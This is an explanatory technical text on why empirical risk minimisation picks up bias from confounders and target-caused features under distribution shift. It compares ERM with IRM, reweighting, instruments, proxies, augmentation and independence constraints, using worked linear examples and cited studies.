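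Ahuja and colleagues extend their framework to polynomial models by replacing the features with their powers and products, which makes the model linear again. The error-feature covariance then has an entry for each of these products, and all the entries have to cancel. In a fully flexible class the requirement is

Σ π^e p^e(x) E^e[ε|X = x] = 0 for almost every x

This is still linear in the weights, so the earlier argument about the corners still applies. If the mean of ε given X is not zero in at least one training environment, only a measure-zero set of weights removes the bias. The conclusion of Proposition 17 therefore holds well beyond linear models, but it assumes that the class contains the pooled conditional mean and that training finds the minimum of the pooled risk, neither of which is certain for a real neural network.

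### Covariate shift: ERM and IRM share a limit

If E^e[Y|X = x] is the same function m(x) in every environment, the pooled conditional mean is a weighted average of identical values, so it equals m(x) whatever the weights. ERM therefore converges to m, which is also the invariant predictor.

IRM converges to the same predictor. The version that Ahuja and colleagues analyse minimises the pooled risk among predictors whose risk in each training environment cannot be lowered by slightly rescaling their output, up to a slack τ. Under covariate shift, m has the lowest possible risk in each environment, so it meets this constraint. It also has the lowest pooled risk, which makes it the unique solution for both methods.

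Their Proposition 4 compares how much data the two methods need to bring the risk within ν of m's, when m belongs to a finite class. ERM needs the number of examples given by the standard bound, (8L²/ν²) · ln(2|H|/δ). IRM needs the larger of

(8L²/ν²) · ln(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/τ²) · ln(2/δ)

where L′ is an upper limit on the gradient with respect to the rescaling. In the earlier example with a thousand models and ν = 0.1, ERM's bound was about 8,500 examples. With L′ = 1 and τ = 0.1, IRM's is about 9,000. If τ is 0.01 instead, the second expression takes over and IRM needs about 590,000. That expression doesn't grow with the number of models, however, so for a large enough class the two requirements differ only by (8L²/ν²) · ln 2.

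These bounds give sufficient sample sizes, but either method might need fewer examples, so similar bounds don't guarantee similar performance. Ahuja and colleagues consider neither method clearly better in the simulated regressions under covariate shift. IRM was slightly closer to the target with 200 examples (0.13 against 0.18), while ERM was closer with 2,000 (0.018 against 0.035).

For parametric models, other methods essentially cannot do better than ERM here. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studies maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed targets most probable. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the negative log-probability as its loss, and with Gaussian noise of fixed variance it is least squares. "Well-specified" means that some parameter value θ* gives the true distribution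 of Y given X.

Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* why the limit is correct. At any fixed x, the expected loss of another parameter θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions, which is never negative. Averaging over x preserves the inequality, so θ* has the lowest risk whatever the distribution of X.

A shift can still make learning slower. Ge and colleagues prove that the excess risk in the new environment shrinks in proportion to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices in the training and new environments, which measure how precisely data from each would determine the parameters. In a linear regression whose d features are standard normal in training but have mean vector α and variance σ² in the new environment, the trace is |α|² + σ²d. For ten features with σ = 1, the trace is 10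 without a shift and 110 when α has length 10, so reaching the same bound takes about eleven times as much data. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no method using the same labelled data can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The result doesn't extend to every flexible model class. Ge and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues (2023), who prove that plain ERM is suboptimal under covariate shift in kernel regression, a method for fitting smooth functions without a fixed formula.

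### Covariate shift with the wrong model

When the model class is too simple to fit the true relationship, ERM's limit depends on where the training data lie. Suppose Y = X² plus noise and the class contains only straight lines. If X is uniform between 0 and 2 in training, the best line is 2x − 2/3. If X is uniform between 1 and 2 in a new environment, the best line there is 3x − 13/6. Excluding noise, the training line has a mean squared error of 0.089 in the new environment, sixteen times that of the best line there.

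A standard remedy comes from Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It multiplies each training example's loss by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

so that the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the risk in the new environment. In the example, the weight is 2 for x above 1 and 0 below, and the fitted line converges to 3x − 13/6. Ge and colleagues prove that there are misspecified cases in which weighted maximum likelihood converges to the best available model and ordinary maximum likelihood does not.

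Weighting is inefficient when the model is correct. In the example, it discards half the data, which would help fit the model if the true relation were a straight line. Shimodaira showed that, with a well-specified model, ordinary maximum likelihood is asymptotically the most efficient of all the weighted versions. Ge and colleagues strengthen this result by comparing maximum likelihood with every possible estimator. Their guarantee for the weighted version also requires the ratio w(x) to be bounded. They argue that modern models are large enough to be approximately well-specified, in which case weighting is often unnecessary.

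Neither a larger model class nor weights that depend only on x will remove the bias in the confounded and anti-causal graphs. A larger class only lets ERM more closely approximate the pooled conditional mean, f_pool, which is itself biased. Multiplying the losses by w(x) changes how much each value of x matters but not the average of Y at that value, so a flexible model still converges to f_pool wherever the weights are positive. To change that average, the weights must also depend on the environment or on Y.

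## How does a confounder bias ERM?

A confounder biases ERM by making a feature informative about the noise in Y. If that feature does not influence Y, ERM wrongly gives it weight but may still estimate the coefficient of Y's cause correctly. If the feature is a cause of Y, ERM gets its coefficient wrong, and there may be no invariant predictor. We can show both cases exactly with two small models, whose noise terms are independent with mean zero and variance 1.

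### Example A: a confounded feature

Let X1 also have variance 1, and let

Y = X1 + ε

X2 = bε + ν

The number b is the strength of the confounding, and it can differ between environments. The invariant predictor uses only X1, with coefficients (1, 0).

For a linear predictor β1X1 + β2X2, the error is (1 − β1)X1 + (1 − bβ2)ε − β2ν. The three terms are independent, so the risk is

(1 − β1)² + (1 − bβ2)² + β2²

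The first square is zero at β1 = 1, and the sum of the other two is smallest at β2 = b/(1 + b²). With unlimited data from one environment, ERM therefore converges to (1, b/(1 + b²)), where its training risk is 1/(1 + b²).

At b = 1, the ERM coefficients on X1 and X2 converge to (1, 0.5). The coefficient on X1 equals its true effect. The training risk is 0.5, compared with 1 for the invariant predictor, because ERM also uses X2 to predict ε.

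The size of the coefficient is a poor guide to how much the model relies on X2. At b = 3 the coefficient is only 0.3, but the training risk has fallen to 0.1. X2 now has variance 10, so even a small weight on it changes the prediction a lot.

X1 keeps its correct coefficient only because it is uncorrelated with X2. If instead X2 = bε + X1 + ν, the best way to extract ε from X2 is to subtract X1, so the coefficient of X1 falls to 1 − b/(1 + b²), which is 0.5 at b = 1.

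### Chest radiographs and the hospital they came from

Ahuja and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, which found that models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest radiographs relied on factors such as the source of the data rather than on disease in the lungs.

Suppose a team collects 1,000 radiographs from each of two hospitals. In the first, 90% of the patients have COVID-19, and in the second 10% do. Each hospital's equipment leaves a recognisable mark on its images. A classifier that uses only the mark is right 90% of the time on both training and held-out images from these hospitals, but the mark is useless for predicting COVID-19 at a third hospital. The hospital is the confounder because it determines both the share of positive cases and how the images look.

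Later diagnostic models often left out other possible confounders. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński et al., 2024) lists published chest X-ray and electrocardiogram (ECG) models that ignore patient information their developers could have used. For the ECG models, this included age, sex and body mass index.

### Example C: a confounded cause

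Now let a hidden variable H affect the cause itself. (The letter B is left for the anti-causal case.)

X = H + ν

Y = X + H + η

X could be a person's schooling, Y their earnings and H their family's wealth, which raises both. The structural coefficient is 1, so one more unit of schooling raises earnings by one unit.

ERM converges to the slope E[XY]/E[X²]. The numerator is E[X²] + E[XH] = 2 + 1 = 3 and the denominator is 2, so the slope is 1.5, which is 50% larger than the true effect. The ERM predictor has a training risk of 1.5, compared with 2 for the structural predictor. Its risk is lower because people with more schooling tend to come from richer families, and the steeper slope reflects this.

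If the variance of H is h instead of 1, the slope becomes

1 + h/(1 + h)

The slope is 1.2 when h = 0.25 and 1.8 when h = 4, because schooling gives more information about family wealth where wealth varies more. The conditional mean of Y given X is this slope times X, so it differs between any two regions with different h. As in the earlier example of doctors who allocate treatment by different rules, no predictor that uses X is invariant.

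This puts example C outside Proposition 17 of Ahuja and colleagues, which shows that ERM is biased for almost every training mixture. They assume that the noise in Y's equation is independent of the causes, but in example C that noise is ε = H + η, and its covariance with X is h. The algebra in their proof still works, and the ERM slope is exactly the structural coefficient plus E[εX]/E[X²]. But the structural predictor is no longer the mean of Y given X, so the argument for using it depends on the possibility of an environment, such as a randomised trial, where X is independent of H.

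Mixing environments doesn't help here, because the covariance h can't be negative and so never cancels.

### The same bias in econometrics

Economists knew of this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Simultaneous Equation Estimation* explains that economists can seldom set their variables by experiment, and that least squares works well only if the error in an equation is uncorrelated with the variables on its right-hand side, which is the condition ρ = 0.

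Leaving out a variable is one way to violate it. If H has effect δ on Y and the regression omits H, each remaining coefficient is off by δ times that feature's coefficient in a regression of H on the features. This is omitted-variable bias, and it explains the errors in both examples. In example C, regressing H on X gives a slope of h/(1 + h), which is the excess in ERM's slope. In example A, the omitted variable is ε. Regressing it on X1 and X2 gives coefficients of 0 and b/(1 + b²), which are the errors in ERM's two coefficients.

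The other way is for X and Y to determine each other. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo analysed this case in a 1943 article, "The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations". The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics entry *Trygve Haavelmo* counts the article as one of the two main contributions behind his 1989 Nobel Prize. According to *Haavelmo's Contributions to Simultaneous-Equations Estimation* (2014), he introduced the method of writing a system of structural equations in his papers of 1943–47, and he estimated, among other quantities, the share of extra income that people spend.

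A simple version of that problem has two equations. Spending S depends on income M, and income is the sum of spending and investment I:

S = 0.6M + u

M = S + I

Let u and I be independent with variance 1. Solving the two equations gives M = 2.5(I + u), so income is correlated with the noise in the spending equation because a burst of spending raises incomes. The least-squares slope is 0.6 + 2.5/12.5 = 0.8, and the extra 0.2 is simultaneity bias. The slope of 0.8 is the right one for predicting spending from income in the same economy, but a government that wants to know how much of a tax rebate people will spend needs 0.6.

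In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) describe both cases in machine-learning terms. They define confounding bias at a point x as the difference between the structural function and E[Y|X = x], and distinguish it from statistical bias, which comes from a model class that is too simple.

### When the slope has the wrong sign

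In example C the confounder exaggerates a real effect, but a confounder can also reverse one. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates environments that differ in the mean of a hidden confounder U. Within each environment Y rises with X, but a linear regression fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues saw similar behaviour from IRM and two other methods designed for OOD prediction.

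Equations from a related set of their simulations show where the reversal comes from:

X = 0.3U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise

The mean of U is −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. Suppose that each noise term has variance 1, as does U within each environment, and that the environments are equally common. Then the slopes are:

| Data used | Slope of Y on X |
|---|---|
| Structural equation | 1 |
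| One environment at a time | 0.45 |
| Both environments pooled | −1.07 |
| The two environment averages only | −5.67 |

U raises X slightly and lowers Y a lot. Within an environment, this cuts the slope by more than half. The mean of U also differs by 4 between the environments, so pooling them turns the slope negative. Adding more environments of the same kind would not help ERM if their means were equally far apart.

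Reddy and colleagues then added summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, to the regression's inputs. These show roughly where U is centred, and the fitted relation between X and Y became positive again. They describe this as recovering the correct relationship. The direction is correct, but with the variances assumed here the coefficient would be 0.45 rather than 1, because U still varies among cases within an environment. The method also needs a batch of unlabelled cases from any new environment, since one case is not enough to compute an average.

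### What an instrument adds

An instrument is a variable Z that shifts X and has no other connection to Y. Akbar and colleagues require Z to be related to X, to affect Y only through X, and to be unrelated to the noise in Y's equation. Z must also carry some information about Y.

In the schooling example, Z could be a lottery for scholarships. Let Z have variance 1 and write X = Z + H + ν. ERM's slope is now 1.33, because family wealth accounts for a smaller share of the variation in schooling. Two-stage least squares removes the rest of the bias. The first stage regresses X on Z and keeps the predictions, which equal Z. The second stage regresses Y on those predictions. Since Y = Z + 2H + ν + η, and Z is independent of the other terms, the slope is exactly 1.

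Investment plays the same role in the spending example. One extra unit of investment raises income by 2.5 and spending by 1.5, so spending rises 0.6 times as much as income.

We can use an instrument to estimate the effect of X, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular person comes from a rich family. As long as the confounding doesn't change, ERM still predicts better, with a risk of 1.67 compared with 2 for the structural predictor.

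The environment label sometimes works as an instrument. If two regions differ in schooling only because their school-leaving ages differ, comparing their averages gives the right coefficient. If they also differ in family wealth, the comparison can be worse than ordinary ERM. In the simulation with U, the environments differ only in the confounder, and using the label as an instrument gives the slope of −5.67 in the table's last row. It is impossible to tell which situation applies from data on X, Y and the label alone.

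### What a proxy adds

Recording the confounder is more useful for prediction, even if the record is inaccurate. Suppose a survey supplies W = H + ω, a noisy measure of family wealth. A regression of Y on both X and W then gives X the following coefficient:

| Features in the regression | h = 0.25 | h = 1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| X and W, with error variance 1 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
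| X and W, with error variance 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| X and H itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A better proxy brings the coefficient closer to 1 and makes it vary less between environments. At h = 1, the more accurate survey also lowers the in-sample risk from 1.5 to 1.17. The predictor is still not quite invariant, because W's coefficient rises from 0.44 to 0.76 as h goes from 0.25 to 4. Reddy and colleagues found the same benefit with weak proxies. They added up to 20 features, each equal to 0.1U plus noise, and the squared error fell as the number of features grew.

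Two proxies can remove the bias in the coefficient of X altogether if their errors are independent of each other and of everything else. The analyst puts one in the regression and uses the other as an instrument for it. Neither proxy has to be accurate, but less accurate proxies require more data.

Blaas and colleagues prove a related result for medical diagnosis, in a setting where a disease Y affects a biomarker X and a patient characteristic V affects both. For instance, a high body mass index (V) can thicken the heart wall (Y) and also alters the ECG (X) that doctors use to detect the thickening. If the distribution of V changes, P(Y|X) generally changes too, but P(Y|X, V) stays the same.

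In one of their simulations, a high reading of X points towards disease in patients with V = 0 and away from it in patients with V = 1. They trained two classifiers, one using only X and the other using both X and V, on a population where 40% of patients had V = 1. The classifier using only X did worse than random guessing when that share rose above 80% in the test population, while the classifier using both stayed at the best achievable level. They chose these parameters to make the effect visible, and with other parameters, leaving V out made almost no difference.

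However, adding a feature can also do harm. Blaas and colleagues also simulated a V that shares a cause with Y but doesn't cause it, and there including V could make the classifier less robust than ignoring it. Example A has the same weakness. Its X2 is a noisy measure of a hidden influence on Y, just as W is in example C, yet X2 is spurious and W is helpful. This is because the equation for W stays fixed between environments while the spread of H changes, whereas the strength b in the equation for X2 changes. Judging a proxy therefore requires knowing whether it is measured the same way in every environment.

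### Data augmentation as a partial remedy

Often nobody has recorded the confounder and there is no instrument. In that case, Akbar and colleagues suggest data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of the data. They call an alteration outcome-invariant if it leaves the value of the structural function unchanged. Blurring the hospital's mark on a radiograph is an example, since it makes no difference to the patient's lungs. Training on features altered this way is equivalent to training on data from an experiment in which someone intervened on those features.

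In example A, adding random noise G to X2 is outcome-invariant. If G has variance g and b = 1, the ERM coefficient of X2 falls from 1/2 to

1/(2 + g)

With g = 2, it is 0.25. The mean squared distance between the fitted predictor and X1, measured on the original features, falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Adding noise to an irrelevant third feature would change nothing, but adding noise of variance 1 to X1, which affects Y, would do harm by reducing X1's coefficient from 1 to 0.5.

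Akbar and colleagues prove that in linear models with Gaussian noise, outcome-invariant augmentation never increases the confounding bias, and reduces it only if the augmentation disturbs features correlated with the noise in Y.

They also propose a stronger version that treats G as something like an instrument. G shifts X2 and is unrelated to the noise in Y, but carries no information about Y, so ordinary instrumental-variable regression has no unique solution. They therefore add α times the ERM risk to the instrumental-variable risk. In example A, this has the same effect as multiplying the variance of G by 1 + 1/α. With g = 2 and α = 0.5, the coefficient of X2 falls to 0.125. In theory a smaller α is always better, but in their simulations with 2,048 examples an intermediate value worked best.

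Akbar and colleagues tested both versions on measurements from a physical device with a known confounder. A laptop screen displayed 3×3-pixel images, a webcam recorded them, and a photodiode measured the light. A hidden variable controlled two LEDs, one affecting the webcam and the other the photodiode. The experimenters had recorded this variable, so Akbar and colleagues could estimate the true relation and compare each method with it. Over 12 datasets of 1,000 examples, augmentation came closer to the true relation than ERM did, and the stronger version came closer still. The result is encouraging, but it does not test the theorem directly. The augmentation was not strictly outcome-invariant, because it added noise to all the pixels, including those that affect the photodiode.

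The method depends on knowing which alterations leave Y unchanged, and we can't learn this from the training data. Such an alteration must also exist, and Example C has none because X is the only feature and any change to it changes Y.

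## How does a feature caused by the target bias ERM?

An effect of the target also helps predict Y, so ERM shifts some weight to it from the cause. In example A, the cause lost no weight. If every feature is an effect of the target, there may be no invariant predictor, though a simple correction is often available.

### Example B: an effect of the target

Let X1, ε and ν be independent with mean zero and variance 1, and let

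Y = X1 + ε

X2 = aY + ν

The number a is the strength of Y's effect on X2, and it can differ between environments. The invariant predictor again has coefficients (1, 0) and a risk of 1.

To improve on it, ERM has to estimate ε. Subtracting aX1 from X2 leaves aε + ν, and the best linear estimate of ε is a/(1 + a²) times that difference. Adding this estimate to X1 gives

X1 + a(X2 − aX1)/(1 + a²) = X1/(1 + a²) + aX2/(1 + a²)

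With unlimited data from one environment, ERM's coefficients therefore converge to (1/(1 + a²), a/(1 + a²)), with a training risk of 1/(1 + a²). At a = 1, both coefficients are 0.5 and the training risk is 0.5, compared with 1 for the invariant predictor.

The coefficient of X2 and the training risk are the same as in example A with b = a. Only the coefficient of X1 differs, because X2 already reflects X1's effect on Y. At a = 1, raising X1 by one unit raises X2 by one unit on average, so the prediction still rises by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If a is zero in a new environment, X2 no longer responds to X1, so the same increase in X1 raises the prediction by only 0.5.

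We can also think of X1 and X2/a as two noisy readings of Y, with error variances of 1 and 1/a². ERM weights each reading by its precision, so at a = 3 the second reading gets nine times the weight of the first, and the coefficient on X1 is only 0.1. Raising X1 by one unit still raises Y by one unit, so reading the coefficient as a causal effect would understate the effect of X1 tenfold.

### Pooling opposite effects

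Suppose that a is 1 in some environments and −1 in the others, and write ā for its average over the pooled data. The formula for linear models then gives these coefficients:

- for X1, 1 − ā²/(3 − ā²)
- for X2, ā/(3 − ā²)

With equal weights, ā is zero and ERM converges to (1, 0) without bias. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, ā is 0.8 and the limit is about (0.73, 0.34). Drawing just a tenth of the data from the opposite environment removes almost half the bias in X1's coefficient and about a third of the bias in X2's.

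A flexible model remains biased even when the environments have equal weights. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, X1 = 2 and X2 = 0. If Y were 2, X2 would probably be well above zero in one environment and well below zero in the other. So X2 = 0 is evidence in both environments that Y is smaller than X1, and the conditional mean of Y is 1 in each. The flexible model therefore predicts 1, while the invariant predictor gives 2. In the confounded graph, the biases from opposite environments can cancel completely in an equal mixture, even for a flexible model. They can't do so here because X2 depends on X1 as well as on ε.

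### When only the noise changes

An effect's regression coefficient can vary between environments even if the equation that generates the effect stays the same. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, Y is X1 plus noise, and X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. X1 and the noise in Y both have variance σ². Only σ² differs between the training environments. Regressing Y on X1 and X2 within one environment gives coefficients of 1/(1 + σ²) for X1 and σ²/(1 + σ²) for X2.

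| Data used | Coefficient of X1 | Coefficient of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| σ² = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| σ² = 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| σ² = 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, pooled equally | 0.06 | 0.94 |

As an estimate of Y, X2 always has an error variance of 1, while X1's is σ². ERM therefore relies more on X2 when σ² is large and more on X1 when it is small. Changing the mixture of environments can't remove the bias, because the covariance between ε and X2 is σ², which is positive in every environment.

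Arjovsky and colleagues use the example to rule out several alternatives to ERM. Minimising the highest training risk amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' risks, so it also gives X2 a large weight. Methods that look for features with the same distribution in every environment reject X1, because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction rejects even the correct regression, because the variance of its residuals, σ², changes between environments.

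If σ² were the only thing that ever changed, the pooled ERM predictor would have a risk of about 0.88 + σ²/256, compared with σ² for the invariant predictor. The invariant predictor would be better only where σ² was below about 0.88. The case against ERM depends on environments where an intervention replaces the equation for X2. Arjovsky and colleagues include environments where X2 is fixed at a value such as a million, and no predictor that uses X2 has bounded risk across all of these.

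### When every feature is an effect

In example B, one feature is a cause of Y and the other is an effect. Schölkopf and colleagues used "anticausal" for a different problem, in which all the features are effects. In their example, reading a handwritten digit, a person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the movements that produce the image.

If the mechanism, P(X|Y), does not depend on how common each value of Y is, P(Y) can change while the mechanism stays the same. This is label shift, and it also changes P(Y|X). For example, suppose Y is uniform between 0 and 4, and X is Y plus noise that is uniform between −½ and ½. The mean of X given Y is Y. The mean of Y given X equals X over most of the range, but its slope falls to ½ when X is within half a unit of 0 or 4. If Y instead ranged from 0 to 2, the upper bend would move from near 4 to near 2, even though the mechanism is the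 same.

The same happens with the medical test described earlier, which is right 90% of the time in both classes. If half the training patients have the disease, ERM learns to predict a 90% probability of disease after a positive result. At a new clinic where only 10% have it, the correct probability is 50%.

This example has no invariant predictor, because the right probability depends on the prevalence. The structural coefficient can't be the benchmark either, because the test result doesn't cause the disease. ERM's limit is correct only for the prevalence in the training pool.

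Researchers disagree about how common anti-causal problems are. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf write in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) that most machine learning tasks are anti-causal. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many datasets, such as images labelled by people, may contain no anti-causal features. As with the photograph of a skin lesion, the same image can fit either description, depending on whether the target is the object's true identity or the annotator's answer.

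### Correcting for new class frequencies

If only P(Y) has changed, the correction is a short calculation. For each class y, compute

w(y) = P_new(y) / P_train(y)

The correction then multiplies the predicted probability of each class by its weight and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the medical test, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for disease and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for no disease. After a positive result, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, so the corrected probability of disease is 50%. The correction changes only the classifier's output, so the model doesn't need retraining, as *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) points out.

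According to *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026), the result is exact if the original probabilities were correct, P(X|Y) has not changed, and the new data contain no class that was missing from training. Real classifiers rarely meet the first condition. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction preserves the size of an error in log odds but can make it larger or smaller as a probability. If the classifier predicted 95% when the correct probability was 90%, the correction would give 68% instead of 50%, turning an error of 5 percentage points into one of 18.

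The new class frequencies are usually unknown, but we can estimate them from unlabelled cases. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names two main approaches. One uses the classifier's error rates. At prevalence p, our test is positive for a share 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) of patients, so if 18% test positive, p must be 10%. The other, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the frequencies, uses it to correct all the predictions, takes the average corrected prediction as the next guess, and repeats. The paper proposes a third method, which was consistently more accurate than expectation-maximisation on two standard image datasets.

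Whether this use of unlabelled data works depends on the causal direction. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that if X causes Y and the mechanism is independent of the distribution of X, more examples of X give no information about P(Y|X). *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) proves a version of this for parametric models: unlabelled data from the new environment don't improve prediction when X causes Y, but always do when Y causes X.

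Reweighting the classes doesn't solve the problem in example B, because it assumes that the distribution of X2 given Y is fixed, and that distribution changes when a changes.

### Which independence constraint to impose

A common way to stop a model from using a spurious feature is to add a penalty during training when its predictions depend on that feature. There are two kinds of dependence, and the causal graph determines which one to penalise.

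Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a recorded attribute Z that should not influence a prediction, such as the genre of a film when the task is to predict a reviewer's star rating from the text. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant if its output would have been the same had Z been different. Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant", for example, should not change the predicted rating. Nobody can observe the review that the same person would have written about a film of another genre, so they derive conditions that can be checked in ordinary data:

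- If Y causes X, the prediction must be independent of Z among cases with the same Y.
- If X causes Y, and a hidden common cause links Y and Z, the prediction must be independent of Z overall.
- If X causes Y, and the link between Y and Z comes from how someone selected the data, the prediction must again be independent of Z among cases with the same Y. This also requires that Z's association with Y be purely spurious.

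In the film example, fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror. Even a perfect predictor would then give romantic comedies higher ratings on average, so making its predictions independent of genre would introduce errors. Comparing only films with the same true rating avoids these errors.

In example A, comparing cases with the same Y is a mistake. X1 and X2 are independent overall, but among cases with the same Y, a high X1 implies a low ε and therefore, on average, a low X2. With b = 1 and Gaussian noise, the correlation between X1 and X2 at a fixed Y is −0.58. A penalty on this dependence would penalise the invariant predictor.

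We can calculate what each constraint does to the best linear predictor in examples A and B, with Gaussian noise, a = b = 1 and X2 as the unwanted attribute:

| Constraint on the prediction | Example A: coefficients | Training risk | Example B: coefficients | Training risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Independent of X2 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, −0.17) | 1.83 |
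| Independent of X2 given Y | (1.09, 0.36) | 0.55 | (1, 0) | 1 |

Each constraint recovers the invariant predictor in one example and fails in the other. In example B, the wrong constraint removes nearly all the useful information, so its risk is close to 2, the risk of always predicting zero. In example A, the wrong constraint leaves most of the bias. It also gives a lower training risk than the right one, so training risk can't be used to choose between them.

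*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) proves a general version of this. It distinguishes attributes that are independent of Y, are effects of Y, share a hidden cause with Y, or are linked to Y by selection. No single independence constraint is valid for all four, so any method that always imposes the same one must fail on some dataset. The right constraint also depends on whether the stable features cause Y or are effects of it. If an attribute shares a hidden cause with Y, the prediction should be independent of that attribute overall when the stable features cause Y, but only among cases with the same Y when Y causes the stable features.

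### Experiments with right and wrong constraints

Veitch and colleagues tested their theory by fine-tuning the language model BERT on Amazon clothing reviews. They compared two penalties, one on the overall dependence between the prediction and Z and one on their dependence within each class.

In one test, the model predicted a review's score, which is a cause of the text. A meaningless tag was added to common words such as "the" and made to correlate with the score. The tag was then switched to see whether the prediction changed. With the within-class penalty, it changed in 1.4% of cases. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty also made the model less accurate.

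The wrong penalty can be worse than none. In another anti-causal task, predicting whether a product was tagged as clothing, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives. It worked better for predicting helpfulness votes, because there the text causes the votes. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance after Veitch and colleagues reversed the association between sentiment and helpfulness.

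They created or adjusted the spurious associations in these reviews themselves. A more natural case is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label. Sentences written to contradict the first often contain words such as "not", and a model can learn to rely on them. The within-class penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of examples the model handled worst and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the other penalty brought no improvement.

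Kaur and colleagues compared constraints on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys. They made the lighting depend on the type of toy and varied that dependence between environments:

| Model's output must be independent of lighting | Accuracy in a new environment |
|---|---|
| No constraint (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each class | 79.7% |
| Within each class and environment | 85.4% |

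The last constraint is the correct one. It has to compare images within an environment because the toys differed between environments, so the shapes that identify each type did too. Even the wrong constraints beat ERM, but Kaur and colleagues tuned the models on validation data from the test environment, which a developer would not normally have. With a stronger penalty, accuracy under the within-environment constraint fell below 40%, while accuracy under the correct constraint hardly changed.

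### Later work on choosing a constraint

These methods require someone to record the spurious attribute. Wang and Veitch replace it with the environment label and describe three cases:

- If the stable features are effects of Y, their distribution should be the same in every environment within each class.
- If they cause Y, and a hidden influence on Y varies, their overall distribution should be the same.
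- If X contains both causes and unstable effects of Y, the distribution of Y given the stable features should be the same. Example B belongs here.

In the first case, P(Y) can still vary, so the best predictor differs between environments even when the features are stable. Wang and Veitch suggest weighting the training examples so that each class is equally common in every environment. People who use IRM often do this already without reporting it. Wang and Veitch point out that the weighting changes which causal structure the method assumes.

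They also show that, in this case, the risk in a new environment is the old risk with each example's loss multiplied by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one. If no class becomes more than twice as common, the risk can at most double. Veitch and colleagues avoid the issue in their transfer guarantee by assuming that P(Y) doesn't change.

Choosing the right constraint doesn't ensure that a model ignores the spurious attribute. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy certain independence conditions, but that satisfying them gives little assurance of invariance. A model can have the same distribution of predictions for two genres and still change its prediction for an individual film if that film's genre were changed.

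Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the right constraint from the data. While learning to predict Y, their method measures how badly a representation violates each of Wang and Veitch's three conditions, and gradually puts more weight on the condition it can satisfy without losing predictive information. It identified the correct structure in synthetic data and in partly synthetic data with a known graph. It also outperformed methods with a fixed constraint on Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits.

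Their proof assumes that one of the three structures is correct and that P(X), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all vary between the training environments. A few similar hospitals might not provide that much variation. Kaur and colleagues also found that, when the stable features are correlated with the environment, observed data aren't enough to determine whether an attribute is an effect of Y, shares a hidden cause with Y or is linked to Y by selection. Distinguishing between these then requires knowledge of how the data arose.

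## How much error does the bias cause in a new environment?

ERM's bias lowers its error in a new environment where the spurious feature's relationship with the target is about the same as in training, and raises it where that relationship has disappeared or reversed. For linear models, a three-term formula gives the exact amount. The same formula helps find a compromise between ERM and the invariant predictor when environments can differ only by a limited amount.

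### The risk in a new environment

Let t be a new environment in which Y = Xᵀβ* + ε still holds, and let δ = β_ERM − β* be the bias vector. ERM's error on a case is

Y − Xᵀ(β* + δ) = ε − δᵀX

Squaring this and averaging over the new environment gives its risk:

R^t = σ² − 2δᵀρ^t + δᵀΣ^tδ

Here σ² is the average of ε², ρ^t the error-feature covariance and Σ^t the second-moment matrix, all in environment t.

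The first term, σ², is the risk of β*. The middle term lowers the risk if the features are still related to the noise in the direction that ERM learned, and raises it if that relation has reversed. The last term is the risk added by using the wrong coefficients. It equals the mean squared difference between the predictions of β* and those of the ERM solution, so it is never negative, and it grows as the features become more spread out or their means move away from zero.

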